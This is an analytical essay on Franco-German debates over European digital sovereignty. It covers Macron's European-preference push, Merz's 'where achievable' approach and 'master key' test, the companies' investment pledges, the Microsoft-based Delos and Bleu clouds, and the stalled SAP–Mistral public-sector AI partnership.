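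France had faced this choice under Macron and picked the American product. In 2019 the government placed the Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical research data, on Microsoft's Azure because the platform's managers judged that no French provider met their technical requirements. A year later the health minister promised to move it within about two years, but it was still on Azure when the summit met. An early move would have delayed researchers and left them with fewer functions, while waiting left health data with a company subject to American law. The government evidently found the disruption to research harder to accept, despite its statements about sovereignty.

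According to Numeum's summary, Macron accepts that sovereignty and innovation have a price but says dependence costs more. Merz said nearly the same that day, and neither gave a figure. The reasoning resembles that for buying insurance, where the premium is due every year and the loss may never come. It is persuasive for systems a state cannot do without for a week, such as tax collection, police records or ministers' email, but much less so for software for booking meeting rooms. But Macron's rule, as heise online reported it, covers every digital solution.

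*Position on "Buy European"*, a June 2026 lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, argues that Europe need not produce everything it buys, and that doing so would be inefficient. It proposes identifying the assets Europe cannot do without before protecting anything. Agence Europe was more sympathetic on the question of cost in February 2026, suggesting that Europe could use the depth of its internal market to absorb the investment that independence requires. That might work for software, where serving another million users costs little, but only if other countries buy the same products. If France preferred French suppliers and Germany preferred German ones, the suppliers in each country would have a small market.

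### From loyalty to minimum content

In 2026 Macron moved from asking buyers to prefer European products towards requiring them to. Macron (2026) said in Davos in January that "there is no European preference today" and that Europe was gradually creating one. In Antwerp on 11 February he asked for a minimum percentage of European content in strategic sectors. He denied that this was protectionism and compared it with the local-content rules that European companies face in America.

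Macron's example of the car industry shows why Europe could not rely on companies to buy European out of loyalty. The EU had protected European carmakers against subsidised Chinese rivals, he said, but some of those carmakers were now turning to Chinese suppliers to cut costs. If companies that have just benefited from protection will not pay more for European steel, there is little reason to expect a bank or a retailer to pay more for European software. Macron also argued that a European content requirement would work in the short run, whereas simpler rules and a single capital market would take years to help.

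The restriction to strategic sectors partly answers the objection about efficiency. But requiring European content does not ensure European control. In the same Antwerp session, Macron said he wanted American companies to build "your data centers, your computing capacities" in Europe instead of only selling there, and he cited 109 billion in investment commitments from the previous year. A data centre built by Amazon near Paris would bring jobs and could contain European steel and cable, but Amazon would still have to obey an American warrant, so the data centre would not qualify for SecNumCloud certification. France's industrial and security aims thus favoured different suppliers, and Macron did not say which aim should take priority.

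The Antwerp speech put Macron at odds with Merz over how to deal with Europe's economic problems, according to Bloomberg's *Macron on Collision Course With Germany Over ‘Buy European’* (2026). The Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands warned in a joint paper that a European preference could add another layer of regulation and drive investment away. Von der Leyen was more favourable, writing to the EU's leaders that week that European preference was "a necessary instrument". Agence Europe concluded that the argument had shifted from whether to have a preference to how to use it.

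The joint paper that France and Germany published on 17 June 2026 did not require anyone to buy anything. CNLL (2026), which represents French open-source companies, pointed out that the paper expressly creates no duty to invest and no extra public spending. CNLL described the paper as doctrine and complained that it had arrived seven months after the summit, although most of its ideas had been public since the autumn of 2025. However, Wildberger said in the BMDS announcement that the two governments wanted to write the subject into future laws.

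The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the Commission had proposed on 3 June, was a better result for France. It would grade cloud services by sovereignty for public buyers. Its certification scheme draws on SecNumCloud, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud*. The proposal revived France's main idea two years after France had lost the argument over the cloud certificate.

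In October 2026 the French state granted a modest €20 million to five partners, including Thales and the provider Cloud Temple, to build a French cloud and AI service for sensitive data by the end of 2028 (Loupia (2026), in *La France finance un consortium pour développer son cloud de confiance*). The German government pays Microsoft at least five times that amount every year.

CADA was still a draft in December. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that critics, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) reported on 27 November that the draft favoured European cloud suppliers, but that this advantage might well disappear from the final text, as the immunity requirement did from the cloud certificate in 2024.

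## Merz's case for sovereignty where it is achievable

Merz agreed with much of Macron's diagnosis but asked less of European buyers. According to heise online, he said at the Berlin press conference that Europe's digital path "must lead to sovereignty", then added "where achievable". He wanted the state to buy more from European suppliers and the EU to cut its rules. Private companies could still buy from anyone, and American companies could still sell in Europe.

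### From power politics to a state that buys

Merz began by telling the summit that Europe's dependence on American and Chinese infrastructure was being used for "power politics", according to the Danish news agency Ritzau, and that Europe must not leave the digital field to those two countries. He had been blunter in September, when he told a conference of the Schwarz Group, which was building a European rival to the American clouds, that the United States no longer observed rules and had changed in a way that would last (Reuters, *Germany's Merz says Europe still far too dependent on software from US*, 2025). His claim that the change would last matters to the argument because a government that expected the next American president to restore the old relationship could wait.

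The Express Tribune quoted Merz as saying, "Digital sovereignty has costs, but the costs of digital dependence are even higher." Whether that is true depends on the system. Suppose a European system costs a ministry €2 million a year more than an American one, and losing the American one without warning would cost €40 million. If the European system removes that risk, it is worth the extra money if the annual chance of such a loss is above one in twenty, but nobody knows the real chance.

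A survey that the digital association Bitkom published five days before the summit, *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025), gives some evidence of how large the loss could be. Of the German companies that import digital goods or services, 89 per cent said they depended on them, and 57 per cent said they could survive for a year at most without them. But the survey covered Chinese hardware and Taiwanese chips as well as American software, and losing all of these is far less likely than losing one service.

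By calling for sovereignty "where achievable", rather than for Europe to make everything itself, Merz accepted that Germany would stay dependent in some fields. He did not list those fields in Berlin.

"Where achievable" is also a different test from the Berlin Declaration's "where it matters most". Advanced AI chips matter a great deal, but Europe has no competitive supplier of them. European software for booking meeting rooms is easy to find but matters little. A government that prioritised by importance would spend its money on the hard cases, while one that prioritised by feasibility would start with the easy ones and could report steady progress even as its most serious dependencies stayed the same. The phrase also makes failure hard to detect, because a minister who abandons a goal can always say it turned out not to be achievable.

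Still, a promise of full independence would have been worse, because Germany would have broken it almost immediately. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the employers' association Danish Industry welcomed Merz's speech. He told Ritzau that dropping the American companies' products overnight was "completely unrealistic and a waste of time".

Merz's main proposal for what the state should do in the meantime was to become an anchor customer, a large and reliable buyer whose orders let young suppliers grow. Software costs a lot to write and little to copy. If an office suite costs €30 million a year to develop, a supplier with 100,000 users has to recover €300 a year from each of them, while a supplier with a million users needs only €30. A big government order therefore lets the supplier charge its other customers less, and a long contract gives its investors some certainty.

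Merz cited defence as a sector where this already happens. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Governments are almost the only buyers of tanks, so they largely decide which manufacturers survive. Most customers for cloud services and office software, however, are private and can choose mature American products. State orders can get a European supplier started, but it then has to win over those private customers. Jarzombek had told the Bundestag committee much the same before the summit.

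The chancellor does not control all public software purchasing in Germany, because the 16 federal states and some 11,000 municipalities buy much of their own. Merz supported joint procurement across borders, which could bring together enough users to matter. His only commitment with a deadline was to give the federal administration "sovereign digital workplaces" within three years. He did not announce a total volume of orders, and suppliers cannot hire programmers based on the term "anchor customer" alone.

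### Choice, open markets and "Buy European"

In his opening speech that morning, Wildberger set out the principle behind the German position, that digital sovereignty is essentially about having a real choice. He said Europe had been a customer and spectator for too long, blamed complicated regulation and inadequate infrastructure, and called AI a possible "digital comeback for Europe", according to heise online. In October he had said that Europe "must be accessible for the global market" and that American companies remained crucial partners, as Milli Chronicle (2025) reported.

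If the aim is choice, a customer's ability to leave a supplier matters more than the supplier's nationality. A ministry that can move its files to another provider within a month is in a stronger position than one tied to a single European company. But a choice between two American suppliers offers little protection against an order from Washington, which could stop both. Wildberger's principle therefore requires at least one good supplier outside American jurisdiction, and somebody has to keep that supplier in business when it isn't the cheapest.

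The state's role as an anchor customer for European technology is in tension with Merz's promise not to exclude anyone who keeps to the rules. EU procurement law generally obliges public buyers to treat bidders equally, and American technology companies can bid through European subsidiaries. Officials cannot choose a cloud service just because it is European. They can write a requirement that favours it, such as protection against extraterritorial law, or wait for legislators to permit a preference.

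This may be why Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public procurement when reporters raised them. Without such a clause, his anchor customer might have to keep buying American products whenever they won the tender. A mild clause that gave European bidders extra points but left the tender open to everyone would fit both of his statements. He would break his promise to law-abiding American bidders if a stricter clause reserved the contract for Europeans. Merz did not say which kind he had in mind.

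Merz paired the buying with a call for fewer rules, saying that needless EU digital regulation should not hold back European innovation, according to the German Federal Government. Simpler rules could help European challengers, because a start-up with ten employees feels the cost of a compliance lawyer more than Google does, but they could also help Google.

### The master key

Merz said that private companies could not really be told what to buy, but that they had to consider who held the "master key to the purchased digital solution".

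The image is of a building whose owner has changed the locks on every flat but kept a key that opens them all. Similarly, a company may have paid for its software and set its own passwords, but the supplier may still be able to read its data, close its accounts, withhold updates or change the terms of the licence. Karim Khan's lost mailbox is an obvious example, since the dispute was over who had switched it off.

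This is a better test for buyers than asking where a supplier has its headquarters. A German accounting program fails if it runs only on an American cloud whose operator can shut it down. An American program might pass, at least for a time, if the customer runs it on its own machines, holds the encryption keys and can carry on without the supplier's help. Applying the test also requires buyers to consider separately whether a supplier can read their data and whether it can stop the service.

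Merz had a reasonable case for leaving the decision to companies. They know their own systems, they pay for the switch, and a carmaker forced to use a weaker product would lose business to foreign competitors that were not. But he also said that every investment was a decision for or against digital sovereignty, which suggests that each company's choice affects others. If most German hospitals, banks and suppliers rent from the same two providers, a single failure or sanction can halt them all at once. Each company bears the whole cost of leaving but gets only part of the benefit, so companies acting sensibly on their own will switch less than Merz would like. This is the best argument for Macron's more demanding rule, and asking companies to think about keys does not answer it.

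### The two governments side by side

Europe.Table's *Sovereignty* (2025) observed the day after the summit that Germany and France "do not agree on everything". The table sets out their positions in Berlin.

| Point | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|
| European preference | The state buys more European products. "Buy European" clauses are possible, and companies decide for themselves. | Preference is the guiding principle in procurement and regulation. Buyers should choose existing European products out of loyalty. |
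| Openness to American companies | Anyone who obeys the rules may compete. | There is no general exclusion, but some providers should not perform important functions. |
| Regulation | Simplify first, and apply the DMA to cloud services. | Simplify too, but put more weight on enforcing the DMA and the Digital Services Act. |
| Tone towards Washington | Warn of power politics, and consider American reactions before acting. | Refuse to be a "vassal", but deny seeking "confrontation". |

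The gap is widest on preference, especially on what to expect of private buyers. It is narrower on regulation than the speeches suggest. Both governments wanted to delay parts of the AI Act, and their joint paper used tough language about American business, accusing some cloud and AI companies of "predatory practices".

Merz and Macron differed in tone partly because they chose different words. Merz had said in Toulon that Europeans would improve their digital rules only in their own interest, according to Agence Europe, and his September remarks about the United States were as harsh as anything Macron said in Berlin. They differed more in how much American retaliation they were prepared to risk. Germany's coalition agreement provided for a "platform levy", a charge on large online platforms. In Berlin Merz said that his government was still discussing what to charge and how, and that it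 would have to ask only afterwards how far the levy "might trigger reactions from the USA". France had taxed the digital revenue of large companies since 2019.

### The German economic interests

Germany had more to lose than France from a trade conflict. In 2024 it exported goods worth about €161 billion to the United States, more than three times as much as France, with cars, machinery and medicines among the largest items. American tariffs would also hurt different companies from those that a European preference would help. If Washington answered such a preference with duties on cars, the policy would hurt Volkswagen while bringing orders to Schwarz Digits.

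Merz returned to this interest after the summit. Speaking to German industry on 23 June 2026, he listed the European Parliament's approval of the tariff agreement with the United States among his reasons for cautious optimism, according to the transcript published by the German federal government.

German companies are also large customers of American cloud providers. Volkswagen built its network for factory data with AWS, and SAP, Germany's biggest software company, offers its products on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A strict rule of origin would disrupt these companies before European providers could match the services they use. But French companies rent from the same American providers, so exports probably explain more of the difference between Berlin and Paris.

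German businesses were divided. Jan Oetjen, the head of the Berlin router manufacturer Fritz, urged both governments to carry out sovereignty measures "uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone", heise online reported. Companies that sell digital products in Europe generally have more to gain from a preference than companies that sell cars in America. Merz did not cite exports to justify his position, and a Christian Democrat who believed in open markets might well have taken it anyway.

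### "A truly existential question"

On 2 November 2026 Merz spoke at the Digital Summit, the German government's technology conference in Berlin. He now called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" and said that Germany must "at all costs, avoid becoming entirely dependent on third parties". He said Germany should aim to develop and operate its own technology along the whole supply chain, from hardware to software, and admitted that this would take an enormous effort. He named Canada and France as partners. Stanciuc (2026), in *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, takes these remarks from a Reuters report.

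This goes well beyond "where achievable", at least as an ambition. Hardware was the clearest example of something Germany could not achieve alone in 2025, and it still was a year later. But the commitment is weaker than the phrase "at all costs" implies, because a country can avoid being *entirely* dependent and still rely on American companies for most of what it uses.

Merz also said that "only if we are front-runners can we be sovereign", a line quoted in German in *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), a commentary by the Berlin digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. This fails his own master-key test, because a ministry holds the key if it runs a second-rate model on its own computers but not if it rents the world's best model from California. The remark makes more sense for companies. A firm whose competitors use a much better model will be under pressure to rent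 it too, so a Europe that falls far behind in AI may lose its independence through thousands of ordinary purchases.

Merz responded to that pressure with a two-track strategy in which German companies would keep using foreign models to stay competitive while Germany and Europe developed their own. The digital rights group objected that German governments had done this for decades and that dependence on American firms had only grown. The objection is strong, because companies build their processes around the tools they rent, and the cost of leaving rises each year. Merz's strategy needs a condition for ending the reliance on foreign models, such as a date or a level of performance at which the state moves its own work to a European model. Yet the critics did not explain how a German manufacturer should compete in the meantime without the best models, and until somebody does, using foreign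 models is hard to avoid.

In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, a commentary on netzpolitik.org, Leisegang (2026) also attacked the means. He wrote that the government was spending a fraction of what American companies invest in AI, and that its plan to loosen data protection would chiefly benefit the dominant American and Chinese firms. This undercuts Merz's argument about rules, because if a European start-up and Google may both train on more personal data, Google has far more of it to use.

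Two weeks before the speech, the German government had celebrated investment pledges from Amazon and Nvidia. Welcoming Amazon is consistent with Merz's statement in 2025 that he would exclude nobody who obeyed the rules. Beckedahl (2026), in *Die Bundesregierung gibt digitale Souveränität auf*, therefore overstates the change in concluding that the government had given up on digital sovereignty altogether. But welcoming Amazon is harder to reconcile with Merz's warning about master keys, since an American company keeps its key wherever it builds the data centre.

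Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, reported that the organisers had either not invited civil society groups or moved them to side events. Wildberger assigned people with doubts about AI to a "Team No" and invited everyone to join his "Team Yes". Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance told Menhard that the summit's discussion of AI had largely lacked substance.

Wildberger again wanted the state to act as an anchor customer, according to dasTECHNO's *Digital-Gipfel 2026* (2026), and aimed to quadruple AI computing power in Germany by 2030. But Stanciuc reported that the Ifo economics institute had found Germany poorly prepared for the AI boom, partly because of weak digital public services and a continued reliance on paper. Public offices that still work on paper have little use for a European AI model, even if the minister wants to buy one.

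## What companies announced and what came of it

European technology companies had already asked for something like Merz's idea of the state as an anchor customer. The day before the summit, the European Tech Organisations published a statement arguing that Europe could produce globally competitive companies if it gave them large customers, more capital and simpler rules.

The associations asked for a European preference in public tenders, but as "an incentive – not an obligation". It is a little surprising that the likely winners did not ask for more. One reason may be that they wanted the preference to cover everything from hardware to applications. Under such a rule, a Paris start-up whose accounting program runs on Amazon's cloud would lose points, and if the preference were an obligation, it would lose the contract.

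On capital, they complained that many promising start-ups were doing similar things separately in different countries. They wanted easier cross-border mergers and progress on the Savings and Investments Union, the EU's plan to steer more household savings into companies. Some companies that cannot raise enough money at home move abroad. DIGITALEUROPE's *A CEO call to action for Europe's competitiveness and security* (2026), a declaration by technology executives, reports that close to 30 per cent of Europe's "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, moved their headquarters abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. A ministry that buys from such a company can end up with an American supplier without switching companies.

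The associations did not mention that mergers would leave buyers with fewer suppliers. If Europe's makers of office software combined into one company, a ministry that wanted to leave Microsoft would have only one European supplier. That fits poorly with Wildberger's view that sovereignty means having a real choice.

The associations objected that start-ups have to deal with 27 national legal frameworks, while large corporations can easily absorb the costs of doing so. They proposed a "28th regime", one set of rules that a start-up could use throughout the EU. But they did not want simplification to weaken the DMA or the Digital Services Act. This is unsurprising, since small companies often compete with the gatekeepers or depend on them to reach customers.

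Some companies did not think they needed state help. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an investor who launched the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance of companies promoting European AI, said that industrial firms chose European AI start-ups because they were "among the best in the world" rather than because they were European. If she is right, those start-ups could do without preferential treatment. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, wanted Europe to apply AI in industries where it was already strong, according to an Agence France-Presse report on SpaceDaily. Both arguments are stronger for specialised software than for cloud services, where a newcomer must spend billions on data centres to match Amazon's services.

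Beltug, Cigref, CIO Platform Nederland and VOICE represent corporate technology buyers in Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Germany. In their *Joint declaration on digital strategic autonomy and European sovereignty*, they asked the governments to agree on a definition of digital sovereignty. A bank willing to pay more for a sovereign product needs to know which products qualify.

### The €12 billion

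Merz thanked companies for pledging to invest more than €12 billion "in Europe as a digital business location", according to the German Federal Government. He gave no further details, and the government's account of the summit doesn't list the pledges. The messaging company Wire, whose chief executive attended, called the money "voluntary company commitments" and saw "limited clarity on execution" (*Key Takeaways from the European Digital Sovereignty Summit 2025 in Berlin*, 2025).

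The sums that companies announced around the summit do add up to about the right figure, however.

| Pledge | Amount | Period | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group: data centre in Lübbenau | About €11 billion | Construction began on 17 November 2025 | No, the project predates the summit |
| EU AI Champions Initiative: 18 partnerships | About €1 billion | Not stated | Partly, since some extend earlier partnerships |
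| Nextcloud: office and collaboration software | €250 million | Five years | Partly, since the company already spends tens of millions a year |
| Total | About €12.25 billion | | |

This is a reconstruction, and Merz may have counted somewhat differently, but it would be hard to reach €12 billion without the Schwarz data centre. heise online includes Schwarz's billions among the investment decisions that companies announced in Berlin. *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"* (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025), in the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, lists the most important company plans, and the largest sum is the €1 billion from the AI Champions.

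So Schwarz alone probably accounted for about nine-tenths of the total. A photograph in The Local's *'Digital sovereignty'* (2025) shows Wildberger breaking ground on the data centre with the two heads of Schwarz Digits in Lübbenau, in eastern Germany, the day before the summit. A company would not decide to spend €11 billion because of a conference the next day, so Schwarz would almost certainly have built the data centre anyway. The summit gave the project more publicity.

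The project still matters for sovereignty because a German company will own the building and operate the machines, so an American court would have no obvious way to make it hand over customers' data. Unlike most European cloud providers, Schwarz had a large and reliable customer before any ministry placed an order, because it first developed its cloud service, Stackit, for its own supermarkets. The group planned to finish the first stage of the data centre by the end of 2027, so in late 2026 the project was under way but it was too early to judge its results.

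Much of the money may leave Europe, though. A few days before the summit, the German government had celebrated Google's plan to invest €5.5 billion in German data centres, and Blankertz expected Google to spend a large part of that on chips from the American company Nvidia. Schwarz faces the same problem if it wants to offer advanced AI, because no European company makes competitive AI chips.

Merz's total evidently left out Google's investment, since Google and Schwarz alone would have exceeded €16 billion. Yet Google was also, in Merz's phrase, investing in Europe as a digital business location. That phrase describes where companies spend their money, but sovereignty depends more on who controls what they build.

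The €1 billion from the AI Champions averages about €55 million across the 18 partnerships. It is unclear how much of this is payments between companies and how much is the partners' own development spending. The initiative already claimed to have mobilised some €20 billion for European AI since its launch at a summit in Paris in February 2025, so the Berlin announcements added about 5 per cent to that total.

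Nextcloud, a German open-source software company, planned to spend part of the €250 million it promised by 2030, or €50 million a year, on AI functions for authorities and companies that do not want to send their data to American providers. If it had already been spending €30 million a year on research and development, €100 million of the total would be new spending, compared with only €25 million if it had been spending €45 million a year.

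The new money was therefore at most about €1.25 billion, and probably a good deal less.

### What the partners in the smaller deals do

The deals that Kerkmann and Bomke list differ a lot in how much they have to do with dependence on foreign technology. The defence deals have the clearest connection. Helsing, a Munich start-up that builds software and weapons for armed forces, and Mistral, which develops AI models, extended their existing partnership. They want to produce models that recognise targets, analyse complex sensor data and give commanders a picture of the battlefield. An army that rented such a model from abroad would depend on the supplier's terms of use and the goodwill of the supplier's government during a war. Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf said Europe had to develop its own technologies "instead of creating new dependencies". The companies gave no date for putting a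 model into service.

Iceye, a Finnish company, operates radar satellites, which can take images through cloud and at night. It planned to build one satellite a week from 2026. Iceye set up a joint venture with the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which contributed its access to military customers, to serve governments that want their own reconnaissance data. The United States had shown why a government might want this in March 2025, when it suspended Ukraine's access to some American satellite images during a political dispute.

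In December 2025 the German armed forces gave the joint venture a contract worth about €1.7 billion for radar images, more than all 18 of the AI Champions' partnerships together. This bore out Merz's statement that defence was the sector where the state already acted as an anchor customer. The contract is limited evidence about office software, because few private companies buy military reconnaissance.

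In the third defence deal, the Berlin start-up Spread AI supplies software that links the data of everyone involved in developing a weapon and builds "digital twins", virtual copies of machines and production processes. Rheinmetall was already using the software to keep its systems ready for action, and the missile manufacturer MBDA was using it to automate part of its quality inspection. The three companies now wanted to use it to shorten development and approval. If an engineer changes a missile component, for example, the manufacturer can see at once which other parts the change affects and which tests it has to repeat, and the approving authority can check the same records instead of waiting for a new file. This could save a lot of time, but it addresses slow European procurement rather than dependence on American software.

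The civilian deals have even less to do with the summit's main worry. Black Forest Labs, a start-up in Freiburg, makes AI models that generate and edit images. Mercedes-Benz uses them in marketing and design. It was already using them when the companies announced the deal, so the pledge had been met from the start. Losing the service would briefly disrupt Mercedes's marketing department but would not stop its factories.

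Still, Black Forest Labs is good evidence for zu Fürstenberg's argument. Its customers include Adobe, Samsung and Meta, which have no reason to prefer European technology, so a company like this needs investors more than it needs a rule about public tenders.

The insurer Allianz agreed to use AI agents from the start-up Parloa to take routine calls, answer standard questions and record claims. Allianz was already running 90 bots from Parloa's competitor Cognigy and had reportedly just extended that contract. Cognigy comes from Düsseldorf, but the Israeli software group NICE had bought it two months before the summit. Allianz may have wanted a second supplier for ordinary commercial reasons. The Parloa deal replaced no American product, and neither company said how many calls Parloa would handle.

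### Delos and Bleu: Microsoft software in European hands

On the day of the summit, SAP and the French cloud provider Bleu signed a declaration promising to help each other in a crisis. For SAP, the agreement concerns Delos Cloud, a subsidiary it founded to serve the German state. From 2026 Delos was to offer Microsoft services to public bodies from its own data centres. Bleu, which belongs to the consultancy Capgemini and the telecommunications company Orange, has a similar plan in France.

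The partners want to help each other detect and repel cyberattacks. SAP told Kerkmann and Bomke that the partners might also set up a joint centre for sharing information or keep backup copies of each other's data, but would settle the details after signing. With such backups, a French ministry could recover its files from Germany if its data centre burned down or lost its cable connections.

Whether either service should be called "sovereign" is disputed, because both depend on software from the company that most worries European governments.

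1. Microsoft writes the software, licenses it to the European operator and supplies updates.
2. The operator, Delos or Bleu, owns or controls the data centre, employs the staff, and installs the updates.
3. The ministry uses the familiar Microsoft programs and keeps its files with the operator.

Like S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that runs Google's software, Delos and Bleu should keep the ministry's files out of reach of an American warrant. Because a European operator manages the accounts, it would also be much harder for anyone in the United States to shut off a single official's mailbox, as happened to Karim Khan.

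They share the weakness of S3NS too, since Washington could forbid Microsoft to supply the updates that keep the software secure.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it ever had to suspend its services. This would give an operator more time, but thousands of engineers maintain the enormous amount of code in a cloud platform, and a team that had never worked on it would struggle to repair it under attack. A government would therefore be unwise to treat the promise as a substitute for a second supplier.

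The crisis agreement between SAP and Bleu is a sensible precaution against a cyberattack, a cut cable or a war that damages data centres in one country, because one partner is likely to be still working when the other is in trouble. It would not help against an American ban on updates, which would hit both at the same moment because both run Microsoft's software. Bleu would be more useful as an emergency partner in a trade conflict if it used different technology.

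At the press conference, Merz proposed a test of who holds the "master key". For Delos, that control is split, since the operator controls access to the system but Microsoft determines how long it stays secure.

There are also objections unrelated to sanctions. Part of every fee goes to Microsoft, so the state's orders help an American company as well as a European one. A ministry that moves to Delos also keeps its Word templates, macros and employees' habits, which makes a later move to openDesk no easier. Blankertz made a related point about the summit as a whole, that Europe's dependence on the large technology companies goes deeper than the choice of supplier.

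A large administration may have hundreds of specialised programs that work only with Microsoft's products. Rewriting them takes years, and in the meantime it still needs somewhere to host its email. Delos can reduce the legal risk without forcing everyone to change software at once. It is a clear improvement for a tax office that would otherwise stay on Microsoft's ordinary cloud, but a worse choice for a small town that could move to openDesk next spring, at least if independence is the aim.

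Germany did not commit to treating Delos as temporary. Merz promised the federal administration sovereign digital workplaces within three years, but heise online reported that he did not say whether it would stop using Microsoft Office. He could therefore keep his promise by moving officials to Microsoft Office on Delos, if his government counts that as sovereign. SAP, Capgemini and Orange therefore have a strong interest in how the grades in CADA would treat such services.

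### The SAP and Mistral plan

The deal between SAP, Mistral and the two governments came closest to what the companies had asked for. A European software company and a European AI developer would work together, with two large states as their customers. Blankertz reported that the companies wanted to build "Europe's first fully sovereign AI stack", meaning everything from the AI models to the programs that officials use.

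SAP's main product is ERP (enterprise resource planning) software, which organisations use to manage their accounts, budgets, purchases and staff. Many German authorities already have it. Mistral develops large language models, the type of AI that reads and writes text. The governments' joint announcement, BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025), covers an ERP system with built-in AI for both administrations, automated financial work, AI agents for officials and citizens, and joint laboratories and training.

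The two products might be used together to check a ministry's invoice for office chairs. The ministry's SAP system would contain the original order and the budget it came from. Mistral's model would read the invoice, suggest how to classify it and compare it with the order. If the supplier had billed for 50 chairs and the ministry had ordered 40, the system would alert an official, who would decide what to do. The partners wanted their AI systems to be traceable, so the system would also record each step for auditors. A similar agent would explain forms to citizens or give them a first indication of whether they qualify for a benefit.

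The governments themselves committed to fairly little. They announced an "intention" to form a partnership, and a board chaired by ministers from both countries to steer it. By mid-2026 they and the two companies were to sign a binding framework agreement on governance, scope and financing. They would then introduce selected applications between 2026 and 2030. They kept the arrangement open to other European suppliers. They did not say how many ministries would take part or what they would pay.

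People nevertheless got the impression that the governments had placed a firm order. Blankertz wrote that both governments had pledged to adopt the partnership's products over those of American technology companies. The ministers encouraged this impression. Amiel said that more than 80 per cent of the digital tools "we rely on" came from outside Europe or were under outside control, and called the plan a chance to promote European products through public procurement. Wildberger expressed support without making a binding commitment, saying "We want to rely on European digital solutions".

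Besides its offer with Mistral, SAP had announced a similar one for the German public sector with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, in September 2025, two months before the summit. The OpenAI offer was to run on Delos.

### "Only a letter of intent"

No agreement had been reached by the middle of 2026. In late September the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that the text was delayed, and on 9 October the newspaper Die Welt reported that the German government had withdrawn from the project. A government spokesperson said that there were no plans to buy from Mistral and that the companies would develop the cooperation further on their own. 凤凰网's *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026), an article from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, summarises both German reports. Its tone is clearly pleased, but German outlets gave the same account. Gerke's *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* ("framework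 contract off the table") also described a German withdrawal.

The digital ministry denied that it had withdrawn, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (14 October 2026). The ministry said that the cooperation was continuing unchanged and that the federal government still relied on European AI.

In early December, the government told parliament that it had not concluded a binding framework agreement with Mistral and SAP. It had signed only a letter of intent, in November 2025, to explore closer cooperation (Deutscher Bundestag's *Keine Verpflichtung bei KI-Partnerschaft von Mistral und SAP* (2026)). This makes the ministry's October denial easier to understand, because if the government had never promised to buy anything, it could stop planning to buy and still maintain that nothing had changed.

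That is formally correct but rather generous to the government, which had announced in November 2025 that all four parties "will formalize their commitment" by a given date. That is more than exploring a possibility. Germany broke no contract, but it missed a deadline it had set for itself on the project it had chosen to show in a glass pavilion outside the summit hall.

Neither the government nor Mistral explained the change. SAP declined to comment on the negotiations and said only that its cooperation with Mistral had not changed. European media suggested two reasons, which 凤凰网 also reported.

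One explanation is that Mistral had a new competitor. The German AI company Aleph Alpha had merged with Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the combined company was also offering sovereign AI to German authorities. The German state has since taken a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, which gives it special rights in the company (*Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, a report by the news agency dpa). Merz also named Canada as a partner in his November speech, which fits this explanation. If Berlin only wanted to be able to choose between two suppliers, it was acting on Wildberger's principle of choice, and this hurt Mistral and the Franco-German plan rather than German sovereignty.

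The other possible reason was the quality of Mistral's models. Christian Kroll, the head of the Berlin search engine Ecosia, had moved his company from OpenAI to Mistral a few months earlier. He now said that Mistral's available models were a year behind the competition, and he was switching to open models, including Chinese ones. Mistral released a new model, Large 4, in early October. It did well on some tasks but overall remained behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers.

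The quality argument is weaker for a ministry than for Ecosia, whose users can switch to Google if the answers disappoint them. A year-old model can sort invoices perfectly well. Checking whether someone qualifies for a benefit is riskier, because a mistake may leave a family without income. If officials did hesitate over quality, they could have limited the agreement to easier tasks at first instead of leaving it unsigned.

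Procurement law may also have been an obstacle, although nobody in the government gave it as a reason. A state that signs a binding agreement with two named companies before holding a tender risks lawsuits from their competitors. The passage that kept the partnership open to other European suppliers would not have solved this, because American companies can also bid.

SAP's full range will not be available in data centres with the SecNumCloud label until 2029, according to LeMagIT's *SAP décline une « souveraineté à la carte »* (2026). Even with a signed agreement, French authorities that need this protection for sensitive data would therefore have faced a further delay, waiting until the last two years of the planned period for some products.

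SAP and Mistral can carry on without the two governments, but SAP is better placed to do so. It has thousands of corporate customers to whom it can sell Mistral's models, while Mistral is much younger and has to pay for expensive computing as it tries to catch up. In July 2026, just after France and Germany were due to sign the agreement, Mistral greatly expanded its partnership with Microsoft (n-tv's *Microsoft und französisches KI-Unternehmen Mistral bauen Partnerschaft aus* (2026)). The lack of an agreement may have had nothing to do with that decision. But European governments had asked Mistral to help them depend less on companies like Microsoft, and by the end of the year the German government had no plans to buy from Mistral.

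## The critics who wanted rights, competition and open source to come first

Mistral's closer partnership with Microsoft fits a warning that Blankertz had published the day after the summit. Blankertz, who works for the anti-monopoly group Rebalance Now, thought the governments had focused too much on which companies Europe should buy from. In her view, Europe also depends on those companies' investors and suppliers.

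### Start-ups and the companies behind them

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can each give a young AI company the money, computing power and customers it needs. The large company buys a stake, and the start-up spends part of the money on renting the investor's data centres and sells its product through the investor's cloud. Blankertz argued that the large companies had captured the cloud market partly through such investments, and that they extract knowledge and profits from the firms they back. A ministry that buys from a European start-up for the sake of sovereignty may therefore be paying one of the large companies it wanted to avoid.

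She said Google has bought or invested in more than 6,000 companies. That figure counts a small stake the same as an outright purchase, so it shows how widely Google invests but not how much it controls.

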